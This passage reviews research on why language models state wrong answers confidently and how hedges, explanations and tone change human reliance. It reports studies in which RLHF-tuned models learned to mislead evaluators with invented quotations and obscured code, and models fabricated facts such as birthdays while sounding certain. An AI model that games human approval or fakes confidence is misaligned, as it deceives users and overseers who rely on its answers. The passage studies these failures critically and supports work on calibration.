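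Research reviewed in *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. *PhantomBench* itself asks models about concepts that do not exist, so any description must be false, and finds that they treat these much as they treat rare real ones. Rare terms are common in specialised fields such as medicine and law, where people often turn to a model because they lack expertise and are therefore less able to recognise an invented answer.

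### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, and they have had some success with common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models work against this effort. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none.

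"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, although its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented details. This kind of scoring also favours precise guesses. "September 30" can earn a point where "sometime in autumn" cannot, and the exact date sounds better informed.

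In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each was in the requested format, and a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ with each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p-(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average, and "I don't know" scores better.

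A count of tests shows that they reward guessing, but it does not measure how much this incentive contributes to any model's confident wording. Developers also have other aims, such as pleasing the people who rate their models' answers.

### What human raters reward

Much of the later training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the training will reward that tone.

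Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording affects how well raters spot errors. They had five models of that time write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either assertive or cautious. Online workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error more carefully themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones.

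The workers counted more factual errors in answers the model wrote when told to be cautious than in answers it wrote without any instruction about tone. The researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A rater in a hurry might therefore mark down the more accurate text. The comparison leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% when the model was told to be cautious.

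Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation does not show which caused the other, since good answers may come across as more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had tuned with RLHF, wrote more assertively than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too. Cohere's Command 52B got good ratings with less assertive text, so developers can apparently raise quality without raising assertiveness as much.

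In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted strengtheners, which raise expressed confidence ("I'm certain it's"), and hedges, which lower it ("I'm not sure, but maybe"), in models' answers. They put 284 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, all in use in 2023. When the prompt was just the question, only 5% of the answers contained any wording about certainty. Most simply stated an answer, and readers rely on such plain statements about as much as on answers marked as certain.

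To find out where this reluctance came from, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. The earlier versions used more hedges than strengtheners, and the versions tuned with RLHF did the opposite. The researchers also used a publicly available reward model to score questions about capital cities followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

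The ratings behind that reward model showed a weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% and 2.72%. So these raters disliked hedging but did not favor words like "certainly". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which reviews the causes of such errors, claims more broadly that raters often prefer "confident, fluent answers". That fits the results of Hosking and colleagues, who asked people to judge the tone of whole answers. The word counts could be compatible with those results, because a flat statement with no marker can sound assertive.

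### Do tuned models become better at convincing people?

Training that rewards whatever raters approve of could make answers more convincing without making them more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

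Tuning raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many outputs were correct, and the evaluators' overreliance rose steeply.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
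| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so the evaluators put no less effort into checking the tuned model's work. In the story task, the untuned model sometimes defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, while the tuned model argued consistently for one and supported it with invented quotations and figures that looked relevant. The tuned model's programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

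The experiment has serious faults, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories. Neither program had much chance of learning to prefer correct answers, so training could improve almost nothing except how persuasive the arguments were.

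Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories and a newer model, using the general chatbot preferences as the reward. This time the training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

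The percentages in the table are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. They are better evidence about training in which the reward cannot depend on the truth. Ordinary RLHF may come close to this when raters cannot check an answer, as with obscure facts or long technical arguments, but it can also reward correctness when they can.

### What models could say about their own certainty

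A model can contain information about whether it is right even when its wording does not show it. According to a chart that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options before reinforcement learning closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was correct.

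Pretraining penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If a model were consistently overconfident, making all its predictions less confident would reduce the penalty, so pretraining should tend to remove consistent overconfidence. Later training stages reward other things, such as a correct final answer or a good rating, and have no built-in correction for overconfidence.

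A model's wording conveys some of this information when a prompt asks for it. Zhou and colleagues also told their models to express how certain they were, in many different phrasings. Of the answers worded as certain, 53% were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones and the 25% that guessing would give. The wording therefore helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but a reader who took "I'm certain" literally would have been wrong almost half the time.

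In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five models to state their confidence as a number. They generated the yes-or-no reasoning questions automatically so that the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. All five models were overconfident, by about 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 and about 60 for the older GPT-3.5. The models stated similar levels of confidence but their accuracy differed widely, so a user could not tell from stated confidence which model was more accurate.

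Stated confidence was more useful for comparing answers from a single model. When GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 expressed complete confidence, their answers were right 80 to 86% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, each 10-point drop in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. If that relationship holds just below the top of the scale, an answer that either model gave as "90% sure" had a 55 to 60% chance of being right. The models' stated confidence was too high, but it gave some indication of which answers were more likely to be right, and someone who knew the pattern could have corrected for it.

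Online participants who answered a sample of the same questions got 66% right and estimated that they had got 70% right. Like the models, they were overconfident when they felt certain, as only 81% of those answers were correct. But they gave about 35% of their answers the lowest possible confidence rating, a fifty-fifty chance, which the models seldom did.

All five models are out of date, and accuracy has improved a great deal since, so the size of the gap may be quite different in current models. A higher score on a reasoning test would not show how large the gap is, because GPT-4o and o1 were more accurate than GPT-3.5 but stated about the same confidence. Each new model would have to be tested again on the kind of question its users ask. Most readers also don't get a confidence percentage, because ordinary reports give an answer without one.

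### When an evaluation scores the prose

Cyber threat attribution, or working out who attacked a computer system, is close to the work of a military intelligence analyst. In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) describe a system of language models that takes technical evidence about an attack, searches past reports, names the likely group and writes a paragraph justifying its choice. They tested it on 30 threat reports published too late for the models to have trained on them. With GPT-4o, the best of four models at this task, the system's first choice of group was right for 19 of the 30 reports (63%), and its first choice of country was right for 87%.

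Rani and Shukla also had GPT-4o, which the system itself used, score each justification paragraph from 1 to 10. The average scores were 8.87 for fluency, 8.73 for coherence, 8.6 for informativeness and 7.03 for clarity. They count these qualities among those that "enhance analyst trust". But GPT-4o was given only the paragraph, without the name of the group responsible, so a well-written justification could score just as highly if it named the wrong group.

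Two of the wrong attributions show what such an account looks like. The system blamed one campaign on APT29 when the group responsible was APT28. Both are hacking groups linked to Russia. To justify its answer, the system listed attack techniques by their standard code numbers and matched the targets to APT29's history. In the other case, it chose Kimsuky over the Lazarus Group, both linked to North Korea, because the attackers' email domains resembled those of a South Korean provider. Both justifications cite real overlaps and are as orderly as correct ones would be.

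Both justifications did name the right group as a second possibility, which helps an analyst more than a bare answer would. But the fluency score does not measure that content. A more informative test would compare the fluency scores for the 19 correct attributions with those for the 11 wrong ones. If the scores were about the same, an analyst could ignore the quality of the prose when deciding which attributions to check.

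### Losing the author

Readers of a human report may notice clues about the writer as well as its polish, such as a cautious colleague's habits or a misused term that shows the writer is new to the subject. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that text from language models removes these clues. "It washes away signals about who the author is," he said in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), an article about the Pentagon's adoption of these tools. He was discussing a US Air Force Research Laboratory paper he co-wrote on how language models make people's writing and reasoning more alike.

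Suppose two analysts write equal numbers of reports, and 95% of one analyst's are correct but only 65% of the other's. A reader who can tell the analysts apart by name or writing style knows which reports most need checking. If a model rewrites both analysts' notes in the same style, and the reports carry no names, the reader can only assume that each report has an 80% chance of being correct. Even if the model adds no mistakes, the reader can no longer tell which reports most need checking.

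A name at the top of each report would restore much of this. But it would not show that the writer was tired or had copied a paragraph without understanding it, as rough prose sometimes does. Dehghani argues the point but does not measure how often officers use such clues or how well they read them. Readers can also misjudge people by their style, for example by doubting an accurate report because its author writes in a second language. A model's even prose could help those authors get a fairer reading.

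## Expressed confidence: how certainty and hedging change reliance

Expressed confidence, or how sure an answer sounds, can change while the model's internal probability stays the same. A model that gave "supply depot" a probability of 60% could write either "It is certainly a supply depot" or "It may be a supply depot", and the reader normally wouldn't see the probability.

The reader's confidence is also separate, and can mean confidence in the model's answer or in their own final answer after weighing the model's. The experiments in this section mostly change the model's wording and then measure the reader's confidence and reliance.

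### Why people believe a sure speaker

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely several stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well calibrated one. An adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions they thought the adviser had made.

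Price and Stone explain this by a confidence heuristic, a shortcut by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Suppose two advisers recommend the same ten stocks, and seven of them rise. One adviser gave each stock a 70% chance of rising and the other gave each 95%. The second adviser was 25 percentage points too confident, but a client who used the shortcut would hire that adviser. The third experiment also suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly, so people probably don't use the shortcut only out of laziness.

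Confidence can reduce credibility once people discover a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed college students testimony from confident and unconfident witnesses. In one experiment, summarised in The Psychologist, the testimony concerned a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but they found the unconfident witness more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

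In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed that both results occur because people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have nothing else to go on, but stop once they can see whether a person's confidence matches that person's accuracy. People seem to have to learn this. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, while children aged five and six did not. But adults do not always penalize overconfidence. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found in 2013 that people who acted confident through posture and tone of voice kept their higher status even after others learned that they had been overconfident.

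The correction also requires feedback on errors, which the experimenters in the witness study supplied. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that accurate advisers gained from displaying confidence, while confident but inaccurate ones received low credibility. It also found that people went back to the confidence heuristic when feedback was unavailable or costly.

People who use a language model often lack such feedback, and a confident mistake they never discover doesn't damage the model's credibility. However, the witnesses' mistake was about a side issue, and it still changed how people saw the rest of their testimony. A reader who catches a model in a confident mistake about a familiar subject might likewise start to doubt what it writes about unfamiliar ones.

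### Hedges in a medical search engine

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model's answers include hedges. In September 2023 they recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded 252 people, mostly to weed out careless work and bots, which left 404. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people would know the answers to, and could use any resources they liked.

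Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and was right for four questions and wrong for the other four. One group saw plain answers that opened with "Yes" or "No". In the second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same, so only the expressed confidence changed. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the length of the answers and the reasons they gave changed along with the certainty wording.

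| Group | Agreed with the system | Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | Own final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the system | 58.4% | not asked | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |

The group without access never saw the system's answers, so its 58.4% agreement rate is how often people reached the same answer on their own. Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the system and confidence in it, and significantly increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed all three measures in the same directions as first-person hedges, but not significantly.

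That does not show that first-person hedges work better. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, none of these three measures differed significantly. When they compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge had the clearer effect on agreement, which fell from 84.7% to 70.9%. With the first-person hedge, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant change.

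Participants in the first-person group were about as accurate when the system's answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%). The group as a whole did better than the group given plain answers, so the occasional hedge may have made people more careful with everything the system wrote. But some participants seem to have relied on the confidence heuristic and taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance. One wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

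Hedging reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, people accepted its answer 67% of the time. People without the system gave the same wrong answer 35% of the time, so roughly half of those acceptances might have happened anyway. People accepted wrong answers 48% of the time when the hedge was in the first person and 52% of the time when it was impersonal.

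The group without the system was also the most accurate. Its members searched the internet themselves for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group given plain answers. The difference in accuracy is partly a result of the study's design, because the system was wrong half the time, which made it worse than a search engine. A more accurate system could well have helped.

### What a hedge costs when the answer is right

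A hedge can lead readers to reject a correct answer. Kim and colleagues examined this in an exploratory analysis, which they had not planned in advance, that separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong. The table restates their accuracy figures as rates of underreliance and overreliance.

| | Right answers rejected, no hedge | Right answers rejected, hedge | Wrong answers accepted, no hedge | Wrong answers accepted, hedge |
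|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 7.8% | 10.8% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group | 5.2% | 16.9% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The first-person hedge thus saved people from 8.4 percentage points of overreliance at a cost of 3.0 points of underreliance. The impersonal hedge saved them from 15.2 points at a cost of 11.7. Both were worth it in this experiment, where half the answers were wrong, but they might not be with a better model. If $w$ is the chance that a hedged answer is wrong, $g$ the fall in overreliance and $l$ the rise in underreliance, the hedge improves the reader's accuracy when

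$$w\,g > (1-w)\,l \quad\text{or}\quad w > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

With these figures, a first-person hedge makes readers more accurate on average when the answer has more than a 26% chance of being wrong, and an impersonal hedge does so when that chance is more than 43%. If a model were wrong only 5% of the time and hedged at random, its readers would be about 10 percentage points less accurate on answers with an impersonal hedge than on the same answers without one.

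The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, $g$ is multiplied by ten, and the thresholds fall to about 3% and 7%. All four thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain, but they show why it matters so much which answers are hedged. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers would prevent just as many wrong acceptances while causing people to reject far fewer right answers.

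Readers also have to guess what a hedge means. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting sources. Five thought the hedges were meant to make them check for themselves. A few thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to follow a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who reads a hedge as legal boilerplate has little reason to check the answer more carefully.

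### The same phrase in different surroundings

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I.*, tested whether a given phrase always has the same effect. The study shares several authors with *Relying on the Unreliable* and takes its phrases from the model answers collected there. Participants played a trivia game in which they saw a question and only the opening of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer won points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored nothing. The points did not affect anyone's pay. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants in the United States.

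In one experiment, every participant played with two agents. Both used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one also used phrases that expressed strong certainty, and the other also used weak phrases such as "It could be". Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the more certain agent used them and 57.4% when the less certain one did. (The text of the paper gives 49% and 54%, which is the same gap.) For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20%. People apparently judge a moderate phrase against how the speaker usually talks, so it sounds more confident from a speaker who usually hedges.

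Participants also relied on answers more often in college mathematics than in law. They relied on strengtheners 90.1% of the time in mathematics and 83.3% in law, and on weak phrases 14.6% of the time in mathematics and 7.3% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation.

Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" increased reliance by 1.7% on average, less than the paper's summary might suggest, although it made the agent seem much warmer. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between participants who thought the greeting made the agent more competent and those who did not. This is a correlation between two reactions to the same agent, so it does not show that greetings can raise reliance by that much.

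People relied on strengtheners from the surer agent 95.2% of the time and on weak phrases from the less sure one 9.6% of the time. That gap of more than 85 percentage points is far larger than the 6 to 14 points by which a hedge reduced agreement in the medical experiment, probably because players of the game saw only the opening words, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could read an answer, look at its links and search the web. The game is good for comparing phrases, but it exaggerates their effect on readers who have other evidence.

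### Strong wording across languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used the same kind of test to study how often readers would rely on strongly worded wrong answers. They recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in each of their two languages, again with only the opening of the answer. Averaged over the four languages, participants relied on openings with strengtheners 65.42% of the time.

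The rate alone does not show how often people would end up relying on a mistake, because that also depends on the model. The researchers therefore put exam questions to three models from 2024 and counted how many of the answers in strong wording were wrong, which they call the overconfidence rate. Their measure of risk multiplies the two:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = \Pr(\text{reader relies}\mid\text{strong wording})\times\Pr(\text{answer wrong}\mid\text{strong wording})$$

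For GPT-4o in English this gives 0.6634 × 0.1126, or about 7.5%. The other languages work the same way.

| | English | French | German | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader relies on strong wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% | 65.42% |
| GPT-4o: strong wording, wrong answer | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% | 14.38% |
| GPT-4o: overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% | 9.36% |
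| Llama-3.1-8B: strong wording, wrong answer | 37.98% | 62.68% | 76.79% | 69.64% | 61.77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: overreliance risk | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% | 40.47% |

The average risk is therefore nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Both figures are based on the same readers, so the whole difference comes from the models. A newer, more accurate model would have a lower risk even if its readers were no more careful.

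The risk applies only to strongly worded answers. These made up 42% of the English answers in which GPT-4o expressed any degree of certainty, so about 3% of that group would be strongly worded, wrong, and relied on by the reader. The models also expressed a degree of certainty because the prompt asked them to, and in English GPT-4o did so only 29% of the time. Unprompted models mostly give plain answers, which people tend to rely on at least as much as on strongly worded ones, so telling a model to drop words like "certainly" would probably do little good.

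The measure also combines exam questions for the models with geography questions for the readers, and it assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally. That is true by design when nobody sees the answer, but someone who could see it would reject some of the wrong ones. The German figure for Llama-3.1-8B deserves particular caution because the model answered only 23% of the German questions correctly. Guessing would be expected to yield 25%, so the model may have had trouble with the test's format as well as with the facts.

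The Japanese results fit the finding about surroundings. Japanese speakers hedge more by custom, and the models also hedged more in Japanese, with weak phrases in 59% of GPT-4o's answers. But the same bilingual people relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese than in English, including the weak ones. A hedge is less informative where hedging is routine politeness. A model that hedged every answer in English might eventually have the same problem, although nobody in these experiments used a model for long enough to show it.

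### Are readers wrong to trust confident words?

The readers in these experiments arguably did nothing wrong, and if a model puts "certainly" in front of a guess, the fault lies with the model. People usually have a reason for choosing "certainly" over "possibly", and anyone who ignored the difference would misunderstand much of what others tell them.

Models often misuse these words, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews further evidence of this. In one study, models stated an average confidence of 94% whether their explanations were good or bad. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when an explanation might matter most.

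The cross-language figures further support the argument because they show that relying on strong wording can be sensible. About 89% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right, so a reader who relied on 66% of them would reject a third, most of which would also be right. With Llama-3.1-8B in Japanese, 70% of such answers were wrong, and relying on 79% of them would be a serious mistake. The words "I am certain" look the same in both cases, so the reader cannot be blamed for missing the difference.

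GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, and the two Llama models were no more accurate. So a reader who took hedges at face value, as nearly everyone did in the trivia game, would also reject many correct answers. Much of this would be fixed if models hedged the answers most likely to be wrong, a change only developers can make.

Deciding who is at fault for a wrong answer does not protect the person reading it. Even a well calibrated model could still mislead readers, because people interpret the same phrase differently depending on the language, the subject and the surrounding phrases. This is one reason intelligence agencies prescribe standard terms for probability in their reports.

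Developers also have a reason not to add hedges, because they may lose some users if their model expresses uncertainty more honestly. Kim and colleagues' participants had less desire to use the system with first-person hedges (2.91 out of 5) than the one with plain answers (3.25), even though they were more accurate with the hedging system and rated the two about equally trustworthy. In the trivia game, 74% of participants were willing to work with the more confident agent again, compared with only 40% for the less confident one.

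### The reader's confidence in themselves

People also decide how much to rely on a model by judging their own ability. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied this with planning tasks, which are closer to a staff officer's work than trivia questions are. In early 2024 they asked 200 people in the United States to write plans for four events, including a team retreat and a camping trip. Participants could request advice, which the researchers had generated with GPT-4 beforehand so that everyone saw the same content.

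People asked for the AI's advice 81% of the time. Those who were less confident in their own planning or more confident in the AI were more likely to ask, and they followed the advice more closely in their plans. More than half the plans written with advice were over 80% similar to it on an automatic measure.

The researchers had removed one important step from each piece of advice. Of the plans written with advice, 15% included that step, compared with 30% of the plans written without advice. But participants had chosen whether to ask for advice, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and removed three steps from the advice. People who received the advice included 18% of the missing steps, and the others included 25%.

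In the second study, plans written with the advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, against 43.5% for plans written without it. So the advice made plans more complete, but it also made people more likely to overlook the steps it left out. That increase was modest, and most people missed those steps with or without the advice. GPT-4 both wrote the advice and scored the plans, which is a weakness of the study.

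Receiving the advice raised people's confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, despite the gaps in the advice. After the task, people who had received advice and people who hadn't were about equally confident in themselves on average, but self-confidence depended less on its starting level in the group with advice. These figures support a narrower claim than Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that the advice also made people more confident in themselves. Someone who started one standard deviation above or below average would end about 0.79 standard deviations from average without advice and 0.68 with it, still on the same side.

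The advice therefore seems to have reassured people who doubted themselves and slightly unsettled people who did not. In the first study, the people who doubted themselves also relied on the advice most. The evidence that the advice reassured them is statistically weak, and the reassurance had gone by the time people planned another event without advice.

People misled by a model may also feel no less sure of their answers. In the medical experiment, people who saw plain answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 74% for people without the system, but both groups were about equally sure of their final answers (4.30 and 4.22 out of 5). When an answer had a hedge, people's confidence in their final answer was lower by less than 0.2 points.

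Showing uncertainty can lower people's confidence in their own answers without making them check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared displays that marked uncertainty on individual words or word fragments, on relations within the answer, or on the answer as a whole. Marks on individual words increased agreement with the AI without changing how sure people were of their own answers. When relations were marked, people were less sure of their own answers, but they followed fewer links and searched the web less. The researchers suspect that people used the AI's expressed uncertainty as a substitute for looking elsewhere.

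## Explanations and length: when reasons persuade without informing

In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment that people still cite as proof that any reason will do. An experimenter approached people about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if the experimenter gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

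The full results support a narrower claim. When the experimenter had 20 pages, the empty reason did no better than no reason (24% each), while the real one raised agreement to 42%. The groups were also small, roughly 15 to 25 people each. In 1985 Valerie Folkes repeated part of the experiment and found that people agreed less often when the asker could have avoided the situation, for example by waiting, so they had apparently listened to the reason. Langer's team disputed her interpretation. In any case, letting a stranger go first doesn't require believing anything, so the photocopier results are weak evidence about explanations of facts.

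They do illustrate a distinction that matters for language models, between explanations that give the reader something to check and explanations that merely accompany the answer. Two invented sentences show the difference, though both are fluent and both contain a "because". "The bridge will hold the truck, because its limit is 30 tonnes and the truck weighs 22" gives two figures that a reader can compare with the sign and the truck's papers. "The bridge will hold the truck, because its structure is adequate for the load" repeats the answer in other words.

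The reasons a model gives for an answer may also have little to do with how it reached that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT on factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Many took its reasons, especially step-by-step ones, as a description of how it had reached its answers, but one participant who knew more about language models said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

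### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's explanations help readers judge its answers. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and showed each person 40 questions that a model had answered. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. All three models are now old, and the GPT-4o was apparently the smaller version, since the methods section lists gpt-4o-mini.

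On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers first recorded which option a model preferred, then told the model in a separate prompt that this was its answer and asked it to explain. They suspect something similar happens in ordinary use, because once a model has written an answer, the most likely next words are ones that support it.

The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, which the readers never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, divided by the total probability it gave to all four letters. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

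The first 122 participants read default explanations, which were written without any instruction about tone or length, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and guessing would give 0.50. The participants' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. Readers received very little of the information that the models' probabilities contained about which answers were doubtful.

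The readers' confidence was also less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers' calibration error was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the models, mainly because readers were too sure. On the trivia questions, the gap was much smaller (0.17 and 0.14).

Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions so that the model's internal confidence varied fairly evenly from low to high, so readers saw a much larger share of low-confidence answers than they normally would. GPT-4o got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been about 22 points too confident. But this doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because knowing a model's usual accuracy doesn't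 help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Readers who thought they knew a subject did no better than other readers. With GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of a subject's questions right had an AUC of 0.60 in that subject, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference too small to mean much.

### Longer explanations

The other 179 participants saw explanations in the nine combinations of certainty and length described earlier. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave no reasons.

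Certainty and length both had strong effects. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident in those with short ones than in those with no reasons (Bayes factor over 100). The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none.

Long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty, and the data supported "no difference" about four times as strongly as a difference. Both scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, partly because the researchers gave every question each level of certainty about equally often, so "I am sure" was no more common on right answers than on wrong ones.

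One of the physics questions shows why a longer explanation might not help. It asks what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but its short, confident explanation was that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions", which is false. Momentum is conserved, and the moving cart slows down. A reader who knows school physics might catch the error and distrust a correct answer, while other readers see only a technical-sounding reason. The short, unsure explanation ended by recommending linear momentum instead, so the prompts sometimes changed more than the tone.

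Longer explanations also tend to contain more reasons, so the experiment can't show whether readers responded to the number of words or the number of arguments. Peer-review research cited by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that length alone has some effect, since people found longer reviews more persuasive even when they contained the same information. If raters share this preference, training on their ratings will also favour long answers, whether or not the extra detail is useful.

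### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since readers responded to certainty, Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence $p$. They used a simple rule with two thresholds:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{“I am not sure”} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{“I am somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{“I am sure”} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

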